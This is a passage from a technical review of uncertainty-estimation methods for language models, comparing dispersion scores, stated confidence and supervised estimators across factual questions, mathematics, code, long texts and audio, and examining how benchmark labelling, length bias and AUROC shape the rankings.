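Measures of dispersion predict errors fairly well on short factual questions, and even better on school mathematics if the model can solve most of the problems. On programming tasks they do little better than chance. Their accuracy depends much more on the task than on the choice between cosine similarity, entailment models and summary rules.

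### Short factual questions

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only a model's text. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on open-ended questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA. Each model answered 500 questions from each dataset, reasoning step by step before each answer. The sampling methods used five answers to predict whether a sixth was correct, and GPT-5.1 graded the sixth.

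The table gives averages over the twelve combinations of model and question set. For the two rows on stated confidence, the model listed several candidate answers with probabilities that added up to one.

| Method | AUROC | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.156 |
| SEU (average cosine similarity) | 0.765 | 0.208 |
| SPUQ (reworded questions) | 0.776 | 0.145 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 0.781 | 0.133 |
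| Degree score, entailment model | 0.782 | 0.135 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradictions between the answer and the samples) | 0.783 | 0.151 |
| Stated confidence, one query | 0.771 | 0.141 |
| Stated confidence, five queries | 0.825 | 0.086 |
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 |

SteerConf asks a model the same question under prompts that urge more or less caution. It multiplies the model's average stated confidence by a measure of how consistent that confidence was across prompts and by the share of prompts that produced the most common answer. If these three values are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, the result is about 0.43.

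The methods that compare sampled answers score within about two percentage points of one another. Average cosine similarity beat semantic entropy in six of the twelve combinations and lost in the other six, whereas Grewal and colleagues had found it better in every case. It beat the entailment-based degree score in only two of the twelve. Wang and Zhang suggest that correctness depends on details such as names, dates and quantities, which entailment models detect better than embeddings do.

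One of those two exceptions is GPT-5-mini on CoQA, where average cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.763 and the degree score 0.717. The model got about 95% of these questions right, leaving only about 25 errors. Each AUROC therefore has a standard error of around 0.06, so the gap could be due to chance.

Asking the model once for its confidence predicted errors slightly better than average cosine similarity, which required six answers. Asking five times did better than any method that only compares samples. The five-query version also uses the stated confidence to choose which answer to return, but its accuracy was only about one percentage point higher, so this explains little of the difference.

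On TriviaQA, the results depended on how accurate the model was:

| Model | Approximate accuracy | Degree score | SPUQ | Inv-Entropy | Stated confidence, five queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48% | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.797 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3-30B | 73% | 0.837 | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.827 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88% | 0.719 | 0.747 | 0.782 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.863 |

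The degree score was about ten percentage points worse for the two most accurate models. One would expect this if consistent errors make up a larger share of a better model's mistakes, as Tan and colleagues found. SPUQ and Inv-Entropy declined less. Both reword the question, which can expose some consistent errors. Each of the two models made only about 60 mistakes, so a difference of three or four points in one cell means little, but the pattern is the same for both models. The pattern did not appear on HotpotQA, where the degree score was between 0.78 and 0.83 for all four models.

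GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model, is the closest of the four to current practice. Averaged over the three question sets, its AUROC was 0.746 for the degree score and 0.748 for average cosine similarity. Asking it five times for its two best answers with probabilities gave 0.831. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini words the same answer in more varied ways, which makes its answers harder to compare. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so these figures may not apply to them.

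In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods on a different group of models. How well dispersion predicted errors varied by model, even on a single question set. Without step-by-step reasoning, the degree score's AUROC on TriviaQA ranged from 0.57 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.84 for Llama 3.2 3B.

Neither benchmark tests a score based on KL divergence. Ou and colleagues list reverse mutual information in their survey but leave it out of their experiments. The tests of ensembles and self-certainty described earlier used other tasks and measures of success, so they don't show where KL-based scores would rank in the table above.

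### Few possible answers and many

Dispersion predicts errors best when a question has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of the questions and guesses uniformly at random among k options on the rest. With unlimited sampling, dispersion is zero on the questions it knows and equally high on all the others. Every wrong answer is a guess, but some guesses are right, and these have the same dispersion as the wrong ones.

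| Options per question | Accuracy | Share of right answers that are lucky guesses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 33% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 62.5% | 20% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 55% | 9% | 0.95 |

With two options, even the highest possible dispersion means only a 50% chance of error.

Wang and Zhang also used the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of only 0.69, compared with 0.85 for asking the model five times for its two best options and their probabilities. This is probably because TruthfulQA is about popular misconceptions, which a model may repeat in every sample, and because five samples often agree completely, which produces many tied scores. For example, if all five answers agreed on 90% of the questions that a model got right and 60% of those it got wrong, the AUROC could not exceed 0.67.

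The best method on these questions, called T3, had an AUROC of 0.86. The model writes an explanation for each known option as if that option were true, reads all the explanations together, and then assigns probabilities. This forces the model to consider options it might never produce when sampled.

Multiple-choice questions don't need a similarity model, because a short program can extract the chosen letter from each answer and compute the entropy of the letters. The same applies to any task with a short, standard answer, such as a number. If five solutions end in 18, 18, 18, 24 and 36, the entropy is 0.950 nats. An encoder would add only the risk of treating 18 and 24 as nearly the same.

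### Mathematics

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems whose answers are single numbers. Ou and colleagues used it both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The accuracies below are estimated from other figures in their tables.

| Model | Accuracy, answer only | Degree score AUROC, answer only | Accuracy, with reasoning | Degree score AUROC, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3% | 0.46 | 70% | 0.88 |
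| Qwen3-4B | 4% | 0.52 | 83% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 0.62 | 6% | 0.67 |

When the models had to answer without reasoning first, they got almost everything wrong. The few right answers may have been little more than lucky guesses, which wouldn't make a model's answers agree. With reasoning, the Qwen models solved most of the problems. Answers to the same problem agree when the calculations are correct, but mistakes can lead to almost any other number. Llama still solved very few problems with reasoning, and the degree score improved only slightly for that model.

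Counting the distinct meanings among the answers worked nearly as well as the degree score. For Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning, this count had an AUROC of 0.87. Semantic entropy reached 0.74, perhaps because this version weights each meaning by token probabilities, which vary greatly between long solutions. The best method, at 0.93, was BSDetector, which combines agreement among samples with the model's own assessment of whether its answer is correct.

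Ou and colleagues did not test average cosine similarity. In Hamidieh and colleagues' experiments, it had an AUROC of 0.62 on GSM8K, which is much lower than 0.88, but the models and prompts were different.

### Programming

HumanEval contains 164 short programming problems, and automatic tests decide whether each program works. Ou and colleagues report these AUROCs for programs written without prior reasoning, with standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05:

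| Model | Degree score | Model's own probability that its answer is true | BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.41 | – | 0.45 |

The degree score is close to chance for most of these models, and no alternative is reliable for all of them. Letting the models reason first did not help consistently. With reasoning, the degree score was 0.60 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.45 for Qwen3-4B. The DeepSeek row deserves particular caution because the tables imply that DeepSeek-V3 solved only about a third of the problems, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B solved two thirds. Something may have gone wrong in running or marking DeepSeek-V3's programs.

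Ou and colleagues nevertheless rank the degree score and the Laplacian eigenvalue score first overall for answers without reasoning. Their ranking averages seven measures of success over all three tasks, so it doesn't show the poor results on code. For choosing a method for a programming assistant, the HumanEval figures are a better guide than the overall ranking.

Text comparison fails on code for two opposite reasons. A problem usually has many correct programs, which may use a loop, recursion, a library function, or different variable names, so comparing their text can show high dispersion even when they all work. Programs that differ by a single character can also give different results, as when one tests for "less than" and the other for "less than or equal to". Entailment models are poorly suited to either case because they learned from ordinary sentences. A better comparison function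 would run the sampled programs on the same inputs and count those that always return the same results as the same answer.

### Long texts

Because a biography of several paragraphs is rarely all right or all wrong, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) scored each claim separately in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, for biographies of 500 people and for facts about 400 topics in science and geography. For each subject, a model wrote one text to be judged and ten more for comparison. Another language model split the first text into short claims, about 25 on average, and checked them against Wikipedia.

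An entailment model estimates the probability that each of the ten other texts implies a claim, and the average of these probabilities is the simplest good score for that claim. Scoring 25 claims against ten texts takes 250 comparisons. The score had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 on biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 on science and geography. More complicated scores, which linked all the claims and texts in a network, were barely better. Sampling more than five other texts brought negligible gains. Scoring whole sentences instead of individual claims worked less well, with a best AUROC between 0.57 and 0.72, because one sentence often mixes true and false claims.

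Checking whether the other texts imply a claim worked better than checking whether they contradict it, for every model and both sets of topics. A claim that the other texts omit is therefore more likely to be false. This makes sense for biographies, since a model that invents a date or an award will often leave it out or invent a different one next time. Omission is a weaker sign of error when the prompt asks for "some facts" about a mountain or a chemical element, because there are many true facts to choose from and two accurate texts may have few in common. That may be why the scores did worse on science and geography.

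Bouchard and colleagues also compared whole biographies by cosine similarity. The similarity scores correlated with the share of true claims in the text at 0.37 to 0.56, depending on the model. Averaging the entailment scores of the separate claims gave correlations of 0.56 to 0.73. Cosine similarity between whole texts can therefore help estimate how accurate a biography is, but it can't show which claims to remove.

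Removing doubtful claims can make a text much more accurate, but it also removes true claims. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of true claims rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of 100 claims, the filter would remove about 23 of the 28 false claims and 27 of the 72 true ones.

Another approach turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question several times, and compares the answers. It did worse, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.65. The problem is that correct answers can disagree. When asked for Katherine Ryan's profession to check the claim that she was an actor, a model may answer "comedian", "writer" or "presenter", all of which are correct. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this, but the question contains the answer. Asking the models to state their confidence in each claim did better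 than this approach but worse than checking the claims against the other texts.

### Translations and summaries

In the experiments by Vashurin and colleagues and by Hamidieh and colleagues described earlier, dispersion tracked translation quality better than summary quality. One explanation is that a source sentence largely fixes what its translation must say, so translations that differ in meaning usually include at least one mistake. Summaries leave things out by design, so two good ones can select different points. Still, the degree score did much better on summaries in Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman's tests with another model, so the task alone doesn't determine the result.

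### Audio and images

Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, used UNO-Bench, which has 1,000 audio questions, 1,480 visual questions and 1,250 that combine audio and vision. Of the combined questions, 250 are open-ended. They drew six answers to each question from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and from MiniCPM-o 4.5, a model with public weights.

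On audio questions, higher agreement between answers tended to go with errors, the opposite of what agreement-based scores assume. This is possibly because a model that misidentifies a sound does so every time. A measure of how far the answers' embeddings spread out did predict errors on audio. It can differ from agreement because it also reflects differences between answers that a grouping method would put together. But it was at chance on questions that combined audio and vision, so neither kind of score was reliable for all types of input.

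Ghinassi and colleagues propose another use of cosine similarity, which is to compare each step of the model's reasoning with the material that the question is about. An encoder places text, sound and images in the same vector space. The method takes each step's similarity to the input closest to it, then averages these values over the steps. Other scores measure how smoothly one step follows another and whether the steps approach the final answer. In principle, comparing the steps with the input could catch even an error that the model repeats every time.

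These scores then weight the votes for each answer. If four of six reasoning chains end in "violin" with a score of 0.6 each, and the other two end in "cello" with a score of 0.9 each, the weighted support for "violin" is 2.4 / 4.2, or 57%, compared with 67% in an unweighted count.

The gains over a plain count were small. They were systematic with Gemini and mixed with MiniCPM, and largest on open-ended questions that combined several kinds of input. Ties complicate the comparison, because different methods could return different answers when two answers tied for first place, which happened on 29% of the questions with Gemini. The smoothness score also favours very short reasoning, because chains with only one step receive the highest possible score.

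### Learning from labelled answers

The methods in Wang and Zhang's benchmark don't train on answers labeled right or wrong, although some need a little tuning. Supervised estimators train on such labels. APRICOT, one that Wang and Zhang describe, groups similar questions and finds the share that the model answers correctly in each group. It then trains a second model to predict that share from only the question and the answer.

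APRICOT estimates confidence without repeated sampling, so it doesn't measure dispersion. If a model is usually wrong about the capitals of small island states, for example, APRICOT can learn to assign low confidence to such questions even when the model gives the same answer every time. It can't detect an unexpected error in a group of questions that the model usually gets right. Another method in their survey links sampled answers by similarity and trains a neural network to predict correctness from the pattern of links. Wang and Zhang did not include either method in their experiments.

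Hoche and colleagues trained their encoder on thousands of marked answers. Ghinassi and colleagues instead fitted a simple classifier to five of their similarity scores, using as few as 25 labelled examples. The classifier did little better than a single score chosen in advance. The scores had rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.94 with one another, so combining them added little information.

### From a score to a decision

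A system can use an uncertainty score to decide whether to answer a question. It answers if the score is below a chosen threshold, and otherwise abstains, looks for outside evidence, or passes the question to a stronger model or a person.

The benefit depends on the task. Ou and colleagues report the error rate among the answers that a system keeps, averaged over every possible share of answers kept. Qwen3-4B with reasoning got about 17% of GSM8K problems wrong, and using the degree score to decide which answers to keep lowered the average error rate to 4.6%. On HumanEval, about 34% of programs were wrong, and the average error rate with the degree score was 38%, which is worse than abstaining at random.

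There is no universal threshold, because the scores depend on the encoder, the temperature, the length of the answers and the subject matter. A threshold therefore has to come from labelled examples that resemble the system's real use:

1. Collect typical questions, generate answers and scores, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Decide what error rate is acceptable among the answers that the system gives.
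3. Choose the highest threshold that meets this target with a margin for sampling error.
4. Check the threshold on new labelled questions, because a threshold that was the best of many can look better than it is.

If a threshold accepts 25 labelled answers and all of them are right, this shows with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about 11%. To show that it is below 5%, the threshold would have to accept 59 answers with no errors, or 93 with one. If the system abstains on half of all questions, that requires about 120 to 190 labelled examples. These figures hold only if the threshold was fixed in advance.

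Converting a score into a probability also takes labelled data. Wang and Zhang set aside 50 questions for this, and average cosine similarity still had the worst mean calibration error of their sampling methods. The worst single case was Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.55. The model was right about 26% of the time, so its average confidence must have been around 81%. The AUROC was 0.76, however, so the scores ranked answers usefully and the error came from converting them into probabilities. Stating a confidence of 26% for every answer would have given a calibration error near zero, but it wouldn't have helped decide which questions to decline.

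Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that Ou and colleagues discuss, can give a formal guarantee from a small sample. Suppose a system should accept at most 10% of wrong answers, and there are 19 labelled wrong answers. The system accepts a new answer only if its uncertainty score is below the second-lowest of those 19 scores. If a new wrong answer is of the same kind as the labelled ones, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the chance that the system accepts it is at most 2 in 20. With fewer than nine labelled wrong answers, the only way to guarantee the 10% limit is to reject every answer.

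Consistent errors can make this guarantee useless for a score based on dispersion. If two of the 19 wrong answers have zero dispersion, the second-lowest score among them is zero. No answer can score below zero, so the system would have to abstain on every question.

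## Can the tests that rank these measures be trusted?

These tests can be trusted only if they have a sound way of deciding which answers are right. AUROC compares uncertainty scores with labels of "right" and "wrong", and most benchmarks produce those labels automatically. If the mistaken labels tend to agree with an uncertainty score, the score looks better than it is.

### How a benchmark labels answers

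Question sets usually supply a short reference answer to each question, such as "Canberra", and the benchmark needs a rule for comparing the model's answer with it. Many studies use ROUGE-L, which combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is one word and a correct answer has n words, the ROUGE-L score is 2/(n + 1). "Canberra" scores 1, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29, so a benchmark with the common threshold of 0.3 would mark it wrong.

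*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic labels with human labels for 900 answers from three small models. It measures agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Two people who labelled the same 300 answers had a kappa of 0.81. Labels from ROUGE-L, even with a tuned threshold, had a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.47 with the human labels, depending on which model wrote the answers.

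A language model can act as the judge instead, but its accuracy can depend on the prompt. For example, the answer "Canberra, which was founded in 1913" includes a true date that the reference doesn't mention. When the prompt asked whether the reference supported the answer, GPT-5.4 rejected many correct answers of this kind, and its kappa was between 0.02 and 0.31. When the prompt told it to reject only contradictions and false details, its kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.78. Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of about 0.7 or higher with either prompt.

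### Cosine labels for cosine scores

Some benchmarks count an answer as right if its cosine similarity to the reference passes a threshold. According to Valjakka and colleagues, Duan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 in 2024 and Chen, Liu and colleagues used 0.9. Testing an uncertainty score against these labels is circular when the score also depends on cosine similarity, because the encoder's mistakes affect both.

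In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of 0.85. For each question, they had Mistral 7B write one answer from its most likely tokens, 25 sampled answers, one answer with step-by-step reasoning, and one answer to a rewording of the question. From these they computed 31 features, including semantic entropy, average cosine similarity, agreement between the direct and reasoned answers, and several measures based on token probabilities. They trained a classifier on these features, using labelled answers from seven question sets. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy alone.

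The labels make both figures hard to interpret. If the encoder behaves like the general one that Hoche and colleagues tested, a threshold of 0.85 would mark a correct sentence as wrong when the reference is a bare name (similarity 0.36) and mark a copy with the key fact changed as correct (0.91). Long and varied answers to a question may have low similarity both to one another and to a short reference, so dispersion can appear to predict an error when the answer is correct. A classifier trained on the labels can also learn these mistakes. Bera and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are noisy and recommend checking some by hand, but they don't measure how much the labelling raised their result.

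The comparison with semantic entropy is also uneven, because the classifier was trained on labels and semantic entropy was not. Another single feature, which Bera and colleagues call cluster entropy, had an AUROC of 0.28. Reversing its sign would give 0.72, and a classifier can learn to do that from the labels. In one experiment, a classifier with only four features reached 0.78 and one with all 31 reached 0.79, so most of the features added little.

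Pooling the question sets may have raised the AUROC even more. The share of answers labelled wrong ranged from 27% on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, to 85% on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. A score that ignored the model's answers and gave every question the error rate of its question set would have an AUROC of about 0.78, based on the published rates and sizes. (This is approximate because the listed sizes add up to 6,017 instead of the stated 7,617.) Bera and colleagues rescaled each feature within each question set, but the rescaled values can still reveal which set a question came from. For example, an entropy of zero becomes a different number in each set.

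When Bera and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on one question set at a time, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. Smaller training sets may explain part of the drop from 0.81. The AUROC was lowest on BoolQ, which they attribute to the small number of possible answers. That can't be the whole explanation, since the earlier guessing example allowed an AUROC of 0.83 with only two options. The model may have repeated its wrong answers. The labels may also have been poor, because an encoder can place "Yes" and "No" versions of a sentence close together.

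*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) labels answers in a similar way. Its method groups ten answers by cosine similarity, computes an entropy, and raises that entropy if the largest group is small or loosely connected. For Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.73 for semantic entropy. It uses the same embeddings to compute the score and to label the answers.

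In their abstract, they promise to limit the error rate among accepted answers, but their theorem guarantees only that the system accepts at least a chosen share of correct answers, such as 90%. A system that accepted every answer would meet this guarantee, however many were wrong. The theorem also defines a correct answer as one that is similar enough to the reference.

### Length bias

An answer's length can affect both its uncertainty score and its correctness label. Suppose half of a model's answers are short and half are long, and 40% of each are wrong. A benchmark labels the short answers perfectly but marks every long one wrong. Length is unrelated to the true errors, so using it as the uncertainty score should give an AUROC of 0.5, but the benchmark's labels give 0.86.

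*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight uncertainty methods on four models and four question sets, using seven rules to label answers as correct or incorrect. Answer length was competitive with proper uncertainty scores when the labels were based on word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when language models judged the answers. The language model judges also agreed best with human labels on a sample of 450 answers. Agreement between people and a cosine-based rule depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold varied by question set.

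*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much a ranking can change when the same answers are labeled with GPT-4o mini as judge instead of ROUGE-L. The table gives AUROC averaged over three question sets. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model gave its own answer. EigenScore and effective rank measure the spread of the model's internal vectors.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, judge | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, judge |
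|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

Semantic entropy moved from third place to first for Llama and from second to first for Mistral. EigenScore fell sharply for both models, and its correlation with answer length was 0.83 to 0.89. The paper's most striking figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity with Mistral on one question set, but the fall from 0.852 to 0.584 is a 31% drop when measured from the starting value, as is usual.

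Length is sometimes a real sign of error. In the same paper, when the prompt included example answers and the judge supplied the labels, wrong answers tended to be longer. The average length of ten answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence, so length may have varied less in their tests and been less useful as a signal.

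Labelling may also help explain why average cosine similarity did better against semantic entropy in Grewal and colleagues' tests than in Wang and Zhang's. Grewal and colleagues used ROUGE-L labels, while Wang and Zhang used a language model as judge. However, the two studies also used different models and prompts.

### Random mistakes and favourable choices

Labelling mistakes that have nothing to do with an uncertainty score make all scores look worse. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for labels that flip at random with probability p:

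measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

If 10% of labels flip at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 when right and wrong answers are equally common. For a model that is right 90% of the time, a more general formula from Santilli and colleagues gives 0.65, because half of the answers labelled wrong are actually right. Random labelling mistakes therefore lower AUROC more in tests of accurate models. They don't change the expected ranking of the measures, although they can change it by chance in a small test.

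A judge's mistakes may be systematic. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that using a language model to label the test data made error detectors built on language models look better than they were. This could affect comparisons that favour stated confidence, such as Wang and Zhang's, since language models produced both the confidence and the labels.

The choice of judge adds further variation. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a measured AUROC across judges and prompts could be as high as 0.04. Averaging the AUROCs from four judges roughly halved this standard deviation.

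They also deliberately chose the labelling rule that most favoured each method. The probability of an answer's least likely token then ranked among the top three methods in 50% of tests, compared with 13% when they averaged several judges. Semantic entropy rose from 13% to 33%, and even answer length rose from 31% to 56%. A researcher who tries several rules and reports only one could produce the same effect unintentionally.

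### What AUROC and calibration error leave out

AUROC requires a yes-or-no label, so a graded measure of correctness needs a threshold. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, varied the ROUGE-L threshold for counting GPT-3.5's answers to trivia questions as correct. The answer's negative log-probability looked worse than the other uncertainty scores at thresholds below 0.2 and better than all of them above 0.8.

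AUROC also doesn't depend on how common errors are. Suppose a warning system flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, 78% of its warnings are justified. If 5% of answers are wrong, only 16% of its warnings are justified, although the AUROC is the same. AUROC also counts a serious error the same as a trivial one.

Researchers can't compute calibration error directly from dispersion scores, because the scores aren't probabilities. Semantic entropy, for example, can exceed 1. Once researchers convert the scores into probabilities, the calibration error depends on the conversion as well as on the original score.

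Huang and colleagues propose rank-calibration, which asks only that average correctness fall as uncertainty rises. Let reg(u) be the average correctness of answers with uncertainty u, and let U and U′ be the scores of two independently drawn answers. The rank-calibration error is

RCE = E | P(reg(U′) ≥ reg(U)) − P(U′ ≤ U) |,

where the probabilities are over U′ and the average is over U. In practice, the evaluator sorts answers by uncertainty into bins of equal size. For each bin, the evaluator finds the share of other bins that are at least as accurate and the share that are no more uncertain, then averages the gap between the two shares. Suppose four bins, from least to most uncertain, have accuracies of 90%, 60%, 70% and 30%. The two middle bins are in the wrong order and each has a gap of 1/3, while the outer bins have none. The RCE is 1/6, or 0.17.

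This method works for scores on any scale and for graded correctness, so it needs no threshold. But it measures only the order of the bins. Accuracies of 52%, 51%, 50% and 49% would give a perfect RCE of zero, although the score would be almost useless for deciding which answers to trust. The RCE also still depends on how correctness is measured. For Llama 2 Chat on SQuAD at temperature 1, the degree score's RCE was 0.07 when correctness was measured with embeddings and 0.29 when it was measured by word overlap.

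### Hallucination and error

Many papers use "hallucination" to mean any wrong answer, but a hallucination can also be a true statement that the source doesn't support. For example, a model summarising an article might add that Canberra is Australia's capital when the article doesn't say so. The model may add this in every sample, in which case dispersion would be low.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* tests 46 uncertainty scores with Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models. One task uses human labels that mark statements unsupported by a supplied text. The others cover short factual answers, long factual answers, and questions about things that don't exist, which the model should decline to answer. The short-answer task measures whether answers are correct, so only some of the results are about hallucination rather than errors in general.

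Most scores were moderately good at detecting wrong short answers but much closer to chance at detecting unsupported statements. The best method also changed from task to task. For the same model, rankings of the methods on different tasks had an average Kendall correlation of only 0.09 to 0.13, so about 55% of pairs of methods kept their order from one task to another. Rankings for different models on the same task agreed more, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.71.

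For Llama 2 13B, the number of tokens in the answer was the best predictor of unsupported statements, with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the best uncertainty score. Of the shortest fifth of answers, 27% contained an unsupported statement, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. This is partly because longer answers contain more statements that could be unsupported. Among answers of similar length, token count performed close to chance. Llama 2 13B dates from 2023, so these figures may not apply to current models.

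### What a fair test would need

These results suggest several requirements for a benchmark:

1. Define an error before labelling. A test of factual correctness shouldn't reject true details because a short reference omits them.
2. Keep the labels independent of the scores. The encoder or language model that produces a score shouldn't also decide which answers are right.
3. Check a sample of automatic labels against human ones, and average the results over several judges and prompts.
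4. Choose the labelling rule before comparing methods.
5. Report each question set separately, with answer length as a baseline. If the sets are pooled, include a baseline that knows only which set a question came from.
6. Give competing methods the same training labels, or give none of them any.
7. Report how many errors remain at realistic thresholds, alongside AUROC.

Tasks with exact checks avoid many of the labelling problems. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programs that automatic tests can check and texts that must follow fixed rules. On the rule-based texts, most judges ranked the uncertainty methods differently from the exact check, because a valid text can mean something entirely different from the reference. The best methods for code also differed from the best methods for question answering, so exact checks can't replace carefully labelled factual answers.
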